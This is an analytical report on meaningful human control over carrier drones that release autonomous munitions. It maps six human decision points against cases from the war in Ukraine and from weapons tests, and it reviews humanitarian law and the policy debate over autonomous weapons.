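# Meaningful human control when autonomous drones release their own autonomous munitions

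## Carrier drones, the weapons they release and the steps of an attack

A carrier drone is an uncrewed aircraft, boat or vehicle that transports smaller armed drones or munitions and releases them within reach of a target. Soldiers and journalists also call it a mothership. People steer many carriers, and many of the weapons released from them, by remote control. In some pairs, the carrier can fly and release its load without an operator, and the munition can then find and strike a target without one. This arrangement, nested autonomy, complicates an older dispute about meaningful human control, the demand that humans keep enough knowledge of, influence over and responsibility for each use of force. States, lawyers and engineers disagree about how much is enough. Nested autonomy adds the question of which human act to assess, because the last one may occur hours before the explosion and hundreds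 of kilometres away.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy mobile air-defence launchers behind enemy lines but does not know exactly where they are, so the commander approves a strike with two weapons on any launcher of a certain type inside a marked area between dawn and noon. A crew catapults a winged carrier drone into the air. Enemy jamming soon cuts its radio link and blocks satellite positioning, so the carrier navigates by matching camera images to a stored map. After 300 km it releases two small armed drones and turns back. The two drones search the area until something in the camera picture matches a launcher, and then they dive. The crew may learn what the drones hit from a satellite photograph the next day, or may never find out.

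The mission is invented but close to what Ukraine has reported. In May 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital transformation minister, announced the first combat use of a carrier that can deliver two strike drones up to 300 km behind enemy lines. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's AI-powered 'mother drone' sees first combat use, minister says* quotes him as saying that AI "independently identifies and selects targets", without GPS. The example goes beyond his claims in having the carrier return. He described it as reusable on missions within 100 km, so the real aircraft presumably does not return from a 300 km mission.

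Each small drone in the example is a loitering munition, a flying weapon that can wait or search over an area before it dives on a target and destroys itself. Some released munitions fly straight to a set of coordinates instead, and troops launch many loitering munitions from the ground without a carrier. Two drones released together are a swarm only if they share information and divide tasks. For example, one might attack the northern launcher because the other has already chosen the southern one. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and drone makers for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The report, whose evidence runs to about the end of 2024, found only small experiments with swarming.

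The drones receive the commander's "launcher" as a target profile, the set of sensor characteristics that a weapon treats as indicating a target. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper by Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons, contrasts weapons that use such profiles with a gunner shelling a map reference. The gunner applies force to a "where and when", because a person has judged that the target is at that place at that moment. A weapon with a target profile applies force to a "what", because people have fixed only the pattern that sets it off, such as weight for many landmines, sound for certain torpedoes or a radar signature for some anti-missile systems.

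### Four kinds of autonomy

In a mission like this one, "autonomous" may refer to navigation, release, target selection or final guidance. Engineers can automate any of these functions and leave the rest to people, so a drone that flies without a pilot may or may not choose its own target. CSIS reports that Ukrainian firms sell several of these functions as separate modules that fit many different airframes. Each module is a small chip with its software and sometimes a camera.

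In the most ordinary case, a drone automates only navigation. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes autopilots that work without satellite signals or contact with the pilot. Russian drone experts claimed that the autopilot on the Tyuvik, a Russian drone, relies on stored maps and image recognition. A person can still choose the target and fly the attack when a drone has such an autopilot.

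It is rarer for release to be the only autonomous step. For example, a pilot could steer a carrier drone by satellite link, a timer or position reading could open the clamps, and other pilots could take over the small drones as they fall away.

An anti-vehicle mine is an example of target selection alone. It does not move, so it needs no navigation or guidance, but it detonates under anything heavier than about 150 kg without any person judging what the object is.

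When a drone has only final guidance, a pilot flies it by hand and chooses the target, such as a tank, by marking it on the screen. The software only holds the lock and steers the drone the last stretch to that target, even if jamming cuts the picture. CSIS gives a recognition range of about 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in the best conditions.

These differences determine what counts as an autonomous weapon system, which usually means one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, uses this criterion in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Autonomy in navigation, or in locking on to a target already defined, does not by itself qualify. A crude mine therefore counts as an autonomous weapon system,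 while a drone with an excellent autopilot and lock-on does not count on those features alone. ICRC (2016) noted that some missiles and torpedoes already travelled to an area and selected a target there after launch.

Target selection is harder to distinguish from final guidance in manufacturers' statements. A representative of the company behind the Gogol-M, the Ukrainian carrier on which the example is modelled, told the Ukrainian outlet Espreso that its small drones strike "predefined targets" such as air bases and missile sites, and also that they search autonomously in real time. "Predefined" could mean a particular fuel tank, in which case a person has selected the target and the drone only has to reach it, or any aircraft of a listed type, in which case the software selects the target.

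### The six decision points

A person may make a decision at six points in this kind of attack. At each point, it matters who, if anyone, can act and what that person can know.

1. *Target profile.* Developers decide which sensor readings count as a target, and planners may later choose among the profiles on offer. Developers know the sensors, the training images and the test results. They do not know where the weapon will fly or what else in that place will give the same readings. Article 36 has the example of a weapon that reacts to engine heat: the commander means armoured vehicles, but every civilian car in the area fits the profile too. A narrower profile reduces that danger and misses more real targets. Profiles also change, since Ukrainian firms retrain their recognition models as the enemy's decoys and camouflage improve.

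2. *Mission approval.* A commander, working with planners, sets the targets, the area, the duration and the number of weapons. Together these make up the mission authorisation. From reconnaissance the commander may know which enemy units are about, how near civilians live and when the roads are busy. If the weapon is to select its own target, though, the commander will probably not know which object will trigger the strike, or precisely where and when, a point on which the ICRC rests much of its case for new rules.

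3. *Carrier launch.* An operator or launch crew sends the carrier off. They can check the machine and the weather, and they can ask whether the approval still stands and whether fresher intelligence contradicts it. Once jamming cuts the link, no further news reaches the aircraft and the information behind the attack begins to age. That can take a while: the defence publisher Janes puts the Gogol-M's flight time at ten hours.

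4. *Release.* With a working link, an operator orders the release, knowing the carrier's position and perhaps what its camera shows of the ground. Without a link nobody acts, and the clamps open at a place, a time or a sensor reading that a planner entered beforehand. Until then a single recall order could end the whole attack. Afterwards the order has to reach every released munition separately, and those have smaller batteries and weaker radios than the carrier.

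5. *Target selection.* Either an operator picks one object out of the video picture, or nobody does and the software picks whatever fits the target profile. An operator with a clear picture can notice things that no profile contains, for instance that the people around a military-looking lorry are unloading food. With a poor picture the same operator may have only a blurred shape and the software's label for it.

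6. *Final attack or abort.* An operator who watches the dive may see a bus pull up beside the launcher and steer away. This person knows more about the actual strike than anyone before them, and has the least time to use it. If the link has gone, nobody can intervene, and only an abort condition that developers or planners wrote in advance can stop the attack.

In the opening mission, people set the target profile, approve the mission and launch the carrier, but no one acts at release, target selection or final attack. If the jamming lifts and the link can carry video, an operator could make all three decisions with the same aircraft. Which decisions people make therefore depends on the state of the radio link on the day and the crew's orders if it fails, as well as on the hardware.

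### Why armed forces want such systems

Small strike drones are cheap and accurate but do not fly far. In Oleksandra Molloy's study *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, which draws on 38 interviews, a Ukrainian soldier says that a commercial drone with better antennas can fly 15 km out and 15 km back "if we are lucky". Pilots can defeat jamming by steering through a hair-thin glass fibre that unspools behind the drone, but those drones reach only around 10–20 km, according to Army Technology's *Ukraine deploy Gogol-M mothership carrying two FPV drones*. (FPV, or first-person view, means that the pilot sees the drone's camera picture through goggles.) A carrier drone extends their reach. Janes reports that the Gogol-M travels about 300 km and that the drones it carries can then fly another 10–20 km independently.

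The need for range explains why armed forces use carriers, but not why either machine should act without an operator. Operators use satellite links to control the Ukrainian boats that launch strike drones off Crimea, according to Euromaidan Press' *Kyiv, we have a problem*. Molloy also found drones fitted with SIM cards, which let a distant operator correct the aim over the mobile network. Armed forces seek autonomy mainly because they fear that such links will fail. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of the US Congress, gives the ability to operate where communications are degraded or denied as the expected benefit of lethal autonomous weapons.

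The best-known figures in favour of autonomy come from CSIS, which reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach and engage their target from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, and that one or two drones can often do a job that used to take eight or nine. These numbers rest largely on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, and manufacturers have a commercial interest in favourable results. The gain comes from drones that find their way and hold their course when the signal drops, while a person still made the decision to engage, so the figures support autonomy only in navigation and final guidance.

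The case for letting the weapon select its target is narrower. Article 36, which wants strict limits on these weapons, lists their perceived advantages as being able to strike an object whose location is unknown when the attack is approved, to strike faster, and to threaten an area for longer. The launchers in the example fit this case because they move, the link is down, and no one can point them out to the weapon. For a fixed radar or a bridge, a person could select the target before the carrier took off, and the weapon could reach it using coordinates and a good autopilot.

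Operators' safety is another major reason to use carrier drones. A pilot whose drone has a range of 15 km must be within 15 km of the target, where enemy drones and artillery can reach them, whereas a carrier crew can work from far behind the front. Ukraine faces a much larger Russian army, and the officials who spoke to CSIS said their central aim was to take soldiers out of direct combat.

Fedorov put the cost of each carrier operation at around $10,000, which he reckoned was hundreds of times cheaper than a conventional missile strike. He is a minister promoting his country's product, but even at several times that figure, a carrier operation would be much cheaper than a missile strike. The low cost of drones also affects the demand for pilots. By Molloy's figures, Ukraine used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, and at that rate trained pilots can run short before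 drones do.

### The law that applies

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, binds the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, whatever weapon they use. Three of its rules matter most here.

Distinction means that attackers may direct force at combatants and military objectives but not at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose that protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection once they surrender or are too badly hurt to fight. An object's status can also change quickly. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry troops is a military objective only while it is used that way.

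Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Attacking a launcher may be proportionate if it stands in an empty field but not if it stands beside a block of flats, even though it matches the target profile equally well in both places.

Precautions are the practical steps that attackers must take to protect civilians. *Targeting people* (Brehm, 2019) lists them: do everything feasible to verify that the target is not protected, choose weapons, methods and targets so as to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and suspend or cancel an attack to prevent disproportionate harm. The duty to cancel is hard to fulfil in the opening mission, because nobody can reach the drones once the link is lost.

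States are discussing whether autonomous weapons need further rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2026, the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts had the task of formulating, by consensus, elements of a possible new instrument, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*. The United States has its own policy, Directive 3000.09. The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year.

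## What these systems have done in combat and in tests

Both sides in the war in Ukraine use carrier drones, and both have tried out drones that choose their own targets. Evidence that a single attack combined the two is much scarcer. The carriers that soldiers and reporters describe mostly release small drones of a kind that human pilots fly, and the weapons with the best evidence of autonomous target selection took off without a carrier. The maker and promoters of the Gogol-M say it has carried and released drones that chose their own targets, but so far their statements are the only evidence.

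### The Gogol-M

The start-up behind the Gogol-M reported on 26 May 2025 that the aircraft had flown its first autonomous missions, which it described as a trial against Russian targets. Fedorov's announcement followed three days later, with a video. According to the Kyiv Independent, he said the system uses "visual-inertial navigation", which means it works out its position from cameras, a laser scanner and motion sensors. He listed aircraft, air-defence systems and critical infrastructure as possible targets. The newspaper did not report the first mission's location, its target or any damage.

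The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, reviewed the claims on 2 June and wrote that the full effectiveness and autonomy of such carriers were unclear because they were still being tested on the battlefield.

As in the opening example, people must have acted at the first three decision points. It is unknown whether a person ordered the release. Fedorov's wording implies that the software selected the targets and carried out the final attack, but the company's phrase "predefined targets" is ambiguous and could mean that a person chose them earlier.

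### Carriers that release piloted drones

Other carriers are simpler, and there is less reason to doubt their makers' claims. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's new drone ferries FPV drones deep behind Russian lines*, describes the KARA, which sells for about $9,900 on Ukraine's state-run weapons marketplace, roughly what Fedorov said a single Gogol-M operation costs. The KARA can drop bombs, carry FPV drones, dive on a target itself or relay radio signals.

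A small drone flying low loses its radio link when hills or the curve of the earth come between it and the pilot. An aircraft circling above can relay the signals, so the pilot can still choose the target and break off the attack. A carrier that acts as a relay, or works alongside one, therefore keeps these last two decisions under human control.

Russia's nearest equivalent is the Molniya, a winged attack drone made of foam and plywood. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* traces it to volunteers working in garages, whose first version cost around $300. The state then paid for mass production. CSIS cites reports of about 2,200 launches of the twin-engined Molniya-2 in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 of the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition that costs around $50,000.

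Most Molniyas attack by crashing into their targets, but some carry other drones. According to GeekWeek Interia's *Ukraińcy dopadli "statek-matkę". Przenosiła dwa dodatkowe drony*, operators from Ukraine's 25th National Guard Brigade shot down a Molniya carrying two FPV drones. The interception confirms that Russia uses Molniyas this way, but not who would have flown the FPV drones, because the Molniya never released them.

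A Ukrainian soldier with the call sign Liutyi said in *Б'ю навіть по цивільних*, an August 2026 item on the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал, that Russian carriers bring several FPV drones at a time and that Russian troops use them on civilians near the front as well as on soldiers. Ukraine has similar carriers. This is one soldier's testimony about his enemy, but there is now little doubt that both sides use carriers.

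An FPV drone normally has a pilot, but the label does not prove that it has one, since Fedorov also called the Gogol-M's small drones FPVs. A pilot also needs a link that reaches the release area. One Russian version, the Molniya-2R, has a satellite connection, reportedly through Starlink. The aircraft could in principle relay signals to released drones, but CSIS describes it as a reconnaissance aircraft and does not report its use as a relay.

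The evidence for larger Russian carriers is weaker. In early September 2026, people alleged online that Russia was using Shaheds, its long-range attack drones, to carry FPV drones within range of big cities. 24 Канал's *Росіяни запустили нову схему атак* found no reliable confirmation that this had become a real tactic.

At sea, Ukraine has used uncrewed boats as carriers since early 2025, when its navy announced that FPV drones launched from boats had struck Russian air-defence vehicles in the occupied part of Kherson region. People can act at every decision point because the boats have satellite links and pilots fly the small drones. Ukraine unveiled another, very small boat of this kind in July 2026, according to *Ukraine floating FPV drone carrier takes naval warfare to a new level* (Udinmwen, 2026). This boat may or may not have seen combat.

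### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked bombers at four Russian air bases with small drones. Lorries carried the drones, hidden in wooden cabins, to places near the bases. The cabin roofs opened by remote control and the drones flew out. One base, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine.

Despite the great distance, pilots flew the drones in this operation themselves, over the Russian mobile phone network. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that 117 drones took part, with a corresponding number of operators. The SBU added that when some drones lost their signal, software took them along a planned route to a designated target. By the SBU's account, the software was a fallback for finishing attacks on targets that people had already chosen.

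The conflicting damage figures are a reason for caution about official claims in general. The SBU said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that up to 20 were hit, of which about ten were destroyed.

A working network at the place of release made human control possible, but a Gogol-M may not have one at the end of a long flight through jamming.

### The V2U

The V2U is a Russian loitering munition with a warhead of up to 3 kg and a range of about 40–60 km, or over 100 km with a petrol engine. It is probably the clearest example of a weapon that finds and attacks targets with no human at the last two decision points. It is not released from a carrier, but a carrier could one day release something like it.

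CSIS judges that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system, the V2U, in combat. It bases this partly on the components of recovered drones. Those that Ukrainians recovered in June and July 2025 contained LTE modems, which connect to mobile phone networks, so an operator could have had some influence over them. Drones recovered in October and November had no modem or any other means of communication. This left Ukraine with no communications link to jam, but it also meant that a Russian operator could not call the weapon back.

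A missing modem shows that nobody was steering, but not that the drone chose its target, since a drone without a radio could simply fly to a fixed position and explode. For evidence that the V2U chooses its targets, CSIS relies on the drone's computer and software. The V2U carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer made for running AI programs, and reportedly uses YOLOv5, a widely available program for spotting objects in pictures. According to CSIS, this lets the drone recognise vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion, without classifying them by meaning. This is a little odd, as people normally use YOLOv5 to sort objects into named classes. The difference matters because a drone whose target profile is "a moving vehicle" is far more dangerous to civilians than one whose profile is "a tank".

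CSIS also infers from photographs that V2Us coordinate by sight. They fly in groups of six or seven with distinctive markings on their wings, and when air defences knock one out, the others take evasive action and regroup. The markings might let each drone's camera recognise its neighbours, which would let the group act as a swarm without radio, but CSIS says it cannot confirm this.

The V2U's most direct link to civilians is an attack in May 2025. Seven of the drones left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked together. CSIS takes this as evidence that the drones selected targets autonomously and even decided as a group. However, wrecks from June and July still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the drones in May, or at least had the chance to stop them. CSIS gives no casualty count for the attack, but says Russia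 has kept developing the system "despite resulting civilian casualties".

The numbers were small at first. The Institute for the Study of War described what was evidently the same type of Russian drone, with coloured wings, a 3 kg warhead and a Jetson computer. It relayed reports that Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day in test groups of two to six. Even 50 a day is about 1,500 a month, less than one per cent of the drones Ukraine alone was using.

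### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. *NYT* (2026), by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, reports the findings of a New York Times investigation into the attack. The drone was a Molniya, though apparently not a standard model.

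The mass-produced Molniya drone automates only final guidance. According to CSIS, the Molniya's software tracks contrast and movement and cannot tell an armoured vehicle from anything else. The drones over Zaporizhzhia had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside such drones. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets.

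The Russians had not encrypted the drone's computer, so Ukrainian experts could look at the terrain images it used for navigation and at code that they said showed what kinds of targets the drone had learned to recognise and attack. They believe an operator programs the drone to fly to a specific target, such as a petrol station, and the drone picks the exact object to hit, such as a propane tank, as it approaches.

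If they are right, a person chose the petrol station. If the target was the station, a planner selected it and the software only did the final guidance, but if it was a particular tank, the software selected it. Whether the weapon counts as autonomous therefore depends on how finely one describes the target, and definitions of autonomous weapons seldom specify this.

The deaths may not have resulted from the software's choice. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian report on the same investigation, says that the drone hit a wall while flying toward the station and that its wreckage killed the three people. The case is therefore decent evidence that Russia uses drones in a city without anyone controlling them, but much weaker evidence that a machine decided to attack those people.

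Nearly all the technical findings come from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. New York Times reporters did see the wreckage of two similar drones that had failed to explode, and photographed the Nvidia module in each. The wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in their article. Before the July attack, Ukraine had found other drones with a camera and a computer but no antenna. It says Russia has been testing such weapons in Zaporizhzhia since May.

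The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) calls these the first documented civilian deaths from such a weapon. This seems to conflict with CSIS's earlier reference to civilian casualties from the V2U. The claim probably depends on the word "documented", because the Zaporizhzhia case has a date, three known victims and recovered computers, while CSIS's account of the V2U incident includes none of these.

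### Ukraine's own trials

Ukraine has also experimented with autonomous target selection. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a single trial to *New Scientist*, and InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) repeats his account. Quadcopters flew to the front line, then switched on an AI mode called "Terminator", which was supposed to find and attack any target in a set area. Operators later sent piloted drones to check the area and found a couple of dead Russian soldiers.

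Toggweiler, in *Ukraine*, also reports a destroyed lorry and says the trial took place two years before it became public, which would mean around 2024. Kokhanovskyi's company inferred the drones' success from the bodies, but soldiers on a front line die in many other ways, and the company benefits from the story. If the account is accurate, this was an autonomous weapon system with about the broadest target profile possible. People chose the area and launched the quadcopters, then took no further action.

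InternetUA also quotes a Ukrainian commander who says his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people always make the key decisions. Both statements can be true, since one concerns a trial and the other daily practice. The trials have since continued, and in July 2026 Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukrainian forces were using Russian-occupied Crimea to test AI that selects targets independently. By late August, Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests.

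Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March 2026 that they were using the Bumblebee, a drone made by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company, Swift Beat. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports that AI helps the drone distinguish a specific target, lock on and guide itself to the strike, and that the drone can work with or without a pilot, even under jamming. "Without a pilot" might mean that nobody chooses the target or that somebody chooses it before take-off, and a buyer or regulator would need to know which.

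### Swarms

In the best publicly documented Ukrainian swarms, people decide whether to attack. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian forces had used software from the start-up Swarmer more than a hundred times, typically with one scout drone and two drones carrying small bombs. Soldiers set the target and approved the strike. The software planned the routes and the timing and order of the bomb drops. This was a true swarm, and it went beyond the small experiments CSIS had found earlier.

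Software can take over coordinating the drones without also selecting their targets. This still changes human approval, because one person now authorises the actions of several drones and cannot follow each one as a pilot would.

Russia's most ambitious carrier-and-swarm project did not get that far. In 2021 Kronshtadt, a Russian drone manufacturer, presented the Grom, an uncrewed combat aircraft that was to direct up to ten small drones, some as scouts and others as loitering munitions. Kronshtadt also called these small drones Molniya, but they are different from the plywood aircraft of that name. The design was for full nested autonomy, in which the small drones would reassign tasks among themselves, replace one another after losses and work with little need for constant contact with the carrier.

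According to CSIS, Kronshtadt needed an outside partner for the swarm software by 2023, and a year later it could show only a revised airframe. Ukrainian soldiers told CSIS that they had seen no such swarm in use. CSIS argues that because Russia readily sends half-finished systems into combat, the lack of sightings strongly suggests that the swarm never got past the concept stage. By August 2025, industry observers expected Kronshtadt to go bankrupt.

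### Tests away from the war

Some of the largest carriers are controlled in the most conventional ways. In July 2025 the American manufacturers General Atomics and AeroVironment launched Switchblade 600 loitering munitions from an MQ-9A, a large remotely piloted aircraft, at a test range in Yuma, Arizona. They described it as the first launch of that munition from an uncrewed aircraft. A crew flies the MQ-9A by satellite link, and an operator picks the Switchblade's target on video and can call off the dive. Launching from the MQ-9A gives the short-range Switchblade a much longer reach, and people still make all the same decisions as long as both links work.

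In a test in Australia in December 2025, Boeing's MQ-28, an uncrewed jet that flies alongside crewed aircraft, destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile. According to Boeing, a crewed fighter tracked the target and the crew of an airborne command aircraft authorised the shot. The decisive human act was authorising the release. After release, the missile guided itself, as such missiles have done for decades.

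China's Jiutian is the carrier with the largest claimed load. Chinese state media reported its first flight in December 2025 and have said that the aircraft, which can lift about six tonnes, could release a hundred or more small drones. A first flight does not establish that it can do this, and it is not known whether or how operators would control that many drones after release.

### How much of the 2025 scepticism still holds

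In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones on the battlefield at scale, and that promises of an immediate revolution were premature. Earlier evidence supported this. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw". He said that his drones had trouble following moving targets and that FPV cameras could not recognise a target from 500 m away, half the combat range that CSIS's interviewees had given. Both armies were putting much of their effort into fibre-optic drones instead.

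Makers have also overstated autonomy that does exist. ZALA Aero has credited its Lancet with hitting fast-moving Ukrainian sea drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the video told CSIS that the final manoeuvres looked more like a human pilot's. A Lancet operator has, however, described switching on an AI aid called "Ira" that takes over for the last part of the dive. The aid therefore seems real, but how much it contributed to any particular hit is uncertain.

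By autumn 2026 the institute's judgement about final guidance was out of date. CSIS found that every mass-produced version of the Molniya, which Russia launches by the thousand, now has basic machine vision by default. So the claim that a drone can finish an attack after losing its signal no longer needs much special evidence.

The judgement about scale still stands for target selection. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons technology specialist at the University of Notre Dame, wrote in September that a battlefield dominated by fully autonomous drones had not yet arrived. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, thinks hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating within a few years. Ukraine's defence AI chief also spoke of a shift "in the coming years", according to AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026).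 The evidence has improved since 2025. Analysts then had mostly sightings and announcements. They now have drones with no radio and, in Zaporizhzhia, a computer whose contents investigators could read.

Larger weapons reportedly have the same ability. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* cites Ukrainian intelligence on Russian drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose their targets. It also describes Russian researchers' patents for recognising military vehicles and guiding aircraft. The patents are evidence of research, but fall far short of showing that a missile can do this in combat.

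The institute's doubts about the Gogol-M are still justified. Carriers have become cheap and common since 2025, but no public evidence about a munition released by a carrier is comparable to the V2U wrecks, which had computers but no modems. The parts of nested autonomy all appear to exist, and at least one Ukrainian company appears to have combined them, but there appears to be no public information on how well the combination works or how often anyone has used it.

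### The cases against the six decision points

In the table, "human" means a person made the decision, or must have made it for the mission to take place. "Software" means no person acted at that point. For weapons that flew without a carrier, the launch column refers to the weapon's own launch. Piloted drones need no target profile.

| Case and source of the claim | Target profile | Mission approval | Carrier launch | Release | Target selection | Final attack or abort |
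|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gogol-M with two strike drones, May 2025 (minister and maker) | Human | Human | Human | Unknown | Software, as claimed | Software, as claimed |
| Molniya with two FPV drones, shot down by October 2026 (Ukrainian brigade) | Unknown | Human | Human | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ukrainian sea drones with FPV drones, from early 2025 (Ukrainian navy) | Not needed | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human |
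| Operation Spiderweb, June 2025 (SBU and president) | Not needed | Human | Human | Human | Human | Mostly human; software after signal loss |
| V2U, from 2025 (CSIS, from wreckage and sightings) | Human | Human | Human | No carrier | Probably software | Unknown in early versions; software in later ones |
| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 (Ukrainian investigators) | Human | Human | Human | No carrier | Human for the site; software for the object | Software |
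| Aero Center quadcopters, about 2024 (maker) | Human | Human | Human | No carrier | Software, as claimed | Software, as claimed |
| Bumblebee, March 2026 (Ukrainian soldiers) | Unknown | Human | Human | No carrier | Unknown | Human or software |
| Swarmer swarms, by September 2025 (press report) | Unknown | Human | Human | No carrier | Human | Human approval; software timing |
| Switchblade 600 from MQ-9A, July 2025 test (makers) | Not needed | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human |
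| MQ-28 with air-to-air missile, December 2025 test (maker) | Unknown | Human | Human | Human | Human | Missile's own guidance |
| Jiutian, first flight December 2025 (Chinese state media) | Unknown | Unknown | Human | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

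## What meaningful human control requires

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a criticism of British policy. In March 2013 a junior defence minister promised parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Two years earlier, however, a Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described an uncrewed aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds. The note said it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, and that this could be legal. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) argued that the minister's promise was too vague unless Britain explained what control involves, and asked Britain to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

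Article 36 listed three requirements. The people who plan and carry out an attack need adequate information about the target area, the likely effects and the reason for suggesting any particular object as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those involved must also be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 added that setting the parameters of a mission is not enough by itself. The opening example fails this original test because nobody learns before the strike which object the software has picked or why.

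Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, criticises all three requirements in the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* She says that the law already demands such information, that accountability comes after the attack and so doesn't affect how the weapon behaves, and that requiring a human action for each attack loses the speed that armed forces want from autonomy. The loss of speed is a drawback of control, but she accepts that human authorisation would count as control. She seems to dismiss accountability too quickly, since a commander who expects to answer for the result may well choose a smaller search area.

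People soon stopped adding the words "over individual attacks" to "meaningful human control." UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that some people now took the phrase to mean control over weapon systems and others control over certain functions. The difference is large with nested autonomy, because a crew can have excellent control over a carrier and none over the attack that follows.

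Some of the vagueness of "meaningful human control" was deliberate. Heather Roff later developed the idea with Richard Moyes of Article 36. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, she recalls that Moyes privately called it a "political concept" for getting states to negotiate. She thinks the American standard of appropriate human judgment amounts to the same thing. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, regards the Geneva wording, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", as a later version of the same idea.

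### A legal judgement for each attack

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) starts from the premises that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses "fire" because a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, is not really in control.

Roff and Moyes name four elements of control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user should have accurate information about the intended outcome, the weapon and the place where it will operate. A person should start the process while that information is still relevant, and there should be some means of timely intervention. Finally, someone should be accountable to a definite standard. All of these come in degrees, and Roff and Moyes leave the question of how much is enough to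 political negotiation.

They are stricter about where control must lie, inferring that a human must make a legal judgement for each attack, at the tactical level, because the law addresses people who plan or decide on an attack. In their view, orders from a commander at the operational or strategic level are not enough, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to.

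The launcher mission might meet the requirement for timely intervention even with a dead radio link. Roff and Moyes allow the intervention to come from "another system, process, or human", and they say that "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, so an abort condition that planners wrote in advance might count. Old information is a bigger problem, because the commander's picture of what stands near each launcher may be hours out of date by the time the drones arrive.

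The case depends on whether the two strikes are one attack. They arguably are if both launchers stand in the same field. If one is beside a farm and the other is in a town 20 km away, there are two attacks, and nobody has made a legal judgement about either. Roff and Moyes concede that the law does not say how close together the targets of a single attack must be, but they identify weapons that strike scattered objects of one class as a problem. On their account, the mission probably lacks meaningful human control unless the marked area is so small that judging the area amounts to judging the attack.

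Roff and Moyes's standard is harder to meet when a drone releases its own autonomous munitions. The carrier adds distance and delay, and if it holds ten munitions, one approval may lead to ten strikes in ten places. A strike 300 km behind the front may also need permission from a senior headquarters, while Roff and Moyes want the judgement made much lower in the chain of command.

### Enough information to judge lawfulness

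Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre think that many proposed standards describe control that soldiers have seldom had. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on such weapons, said that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a way to abort the attack quickly. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) reply that people have attacked without perfect, real-time knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that an attacker cannot call back a rock after throwing it.

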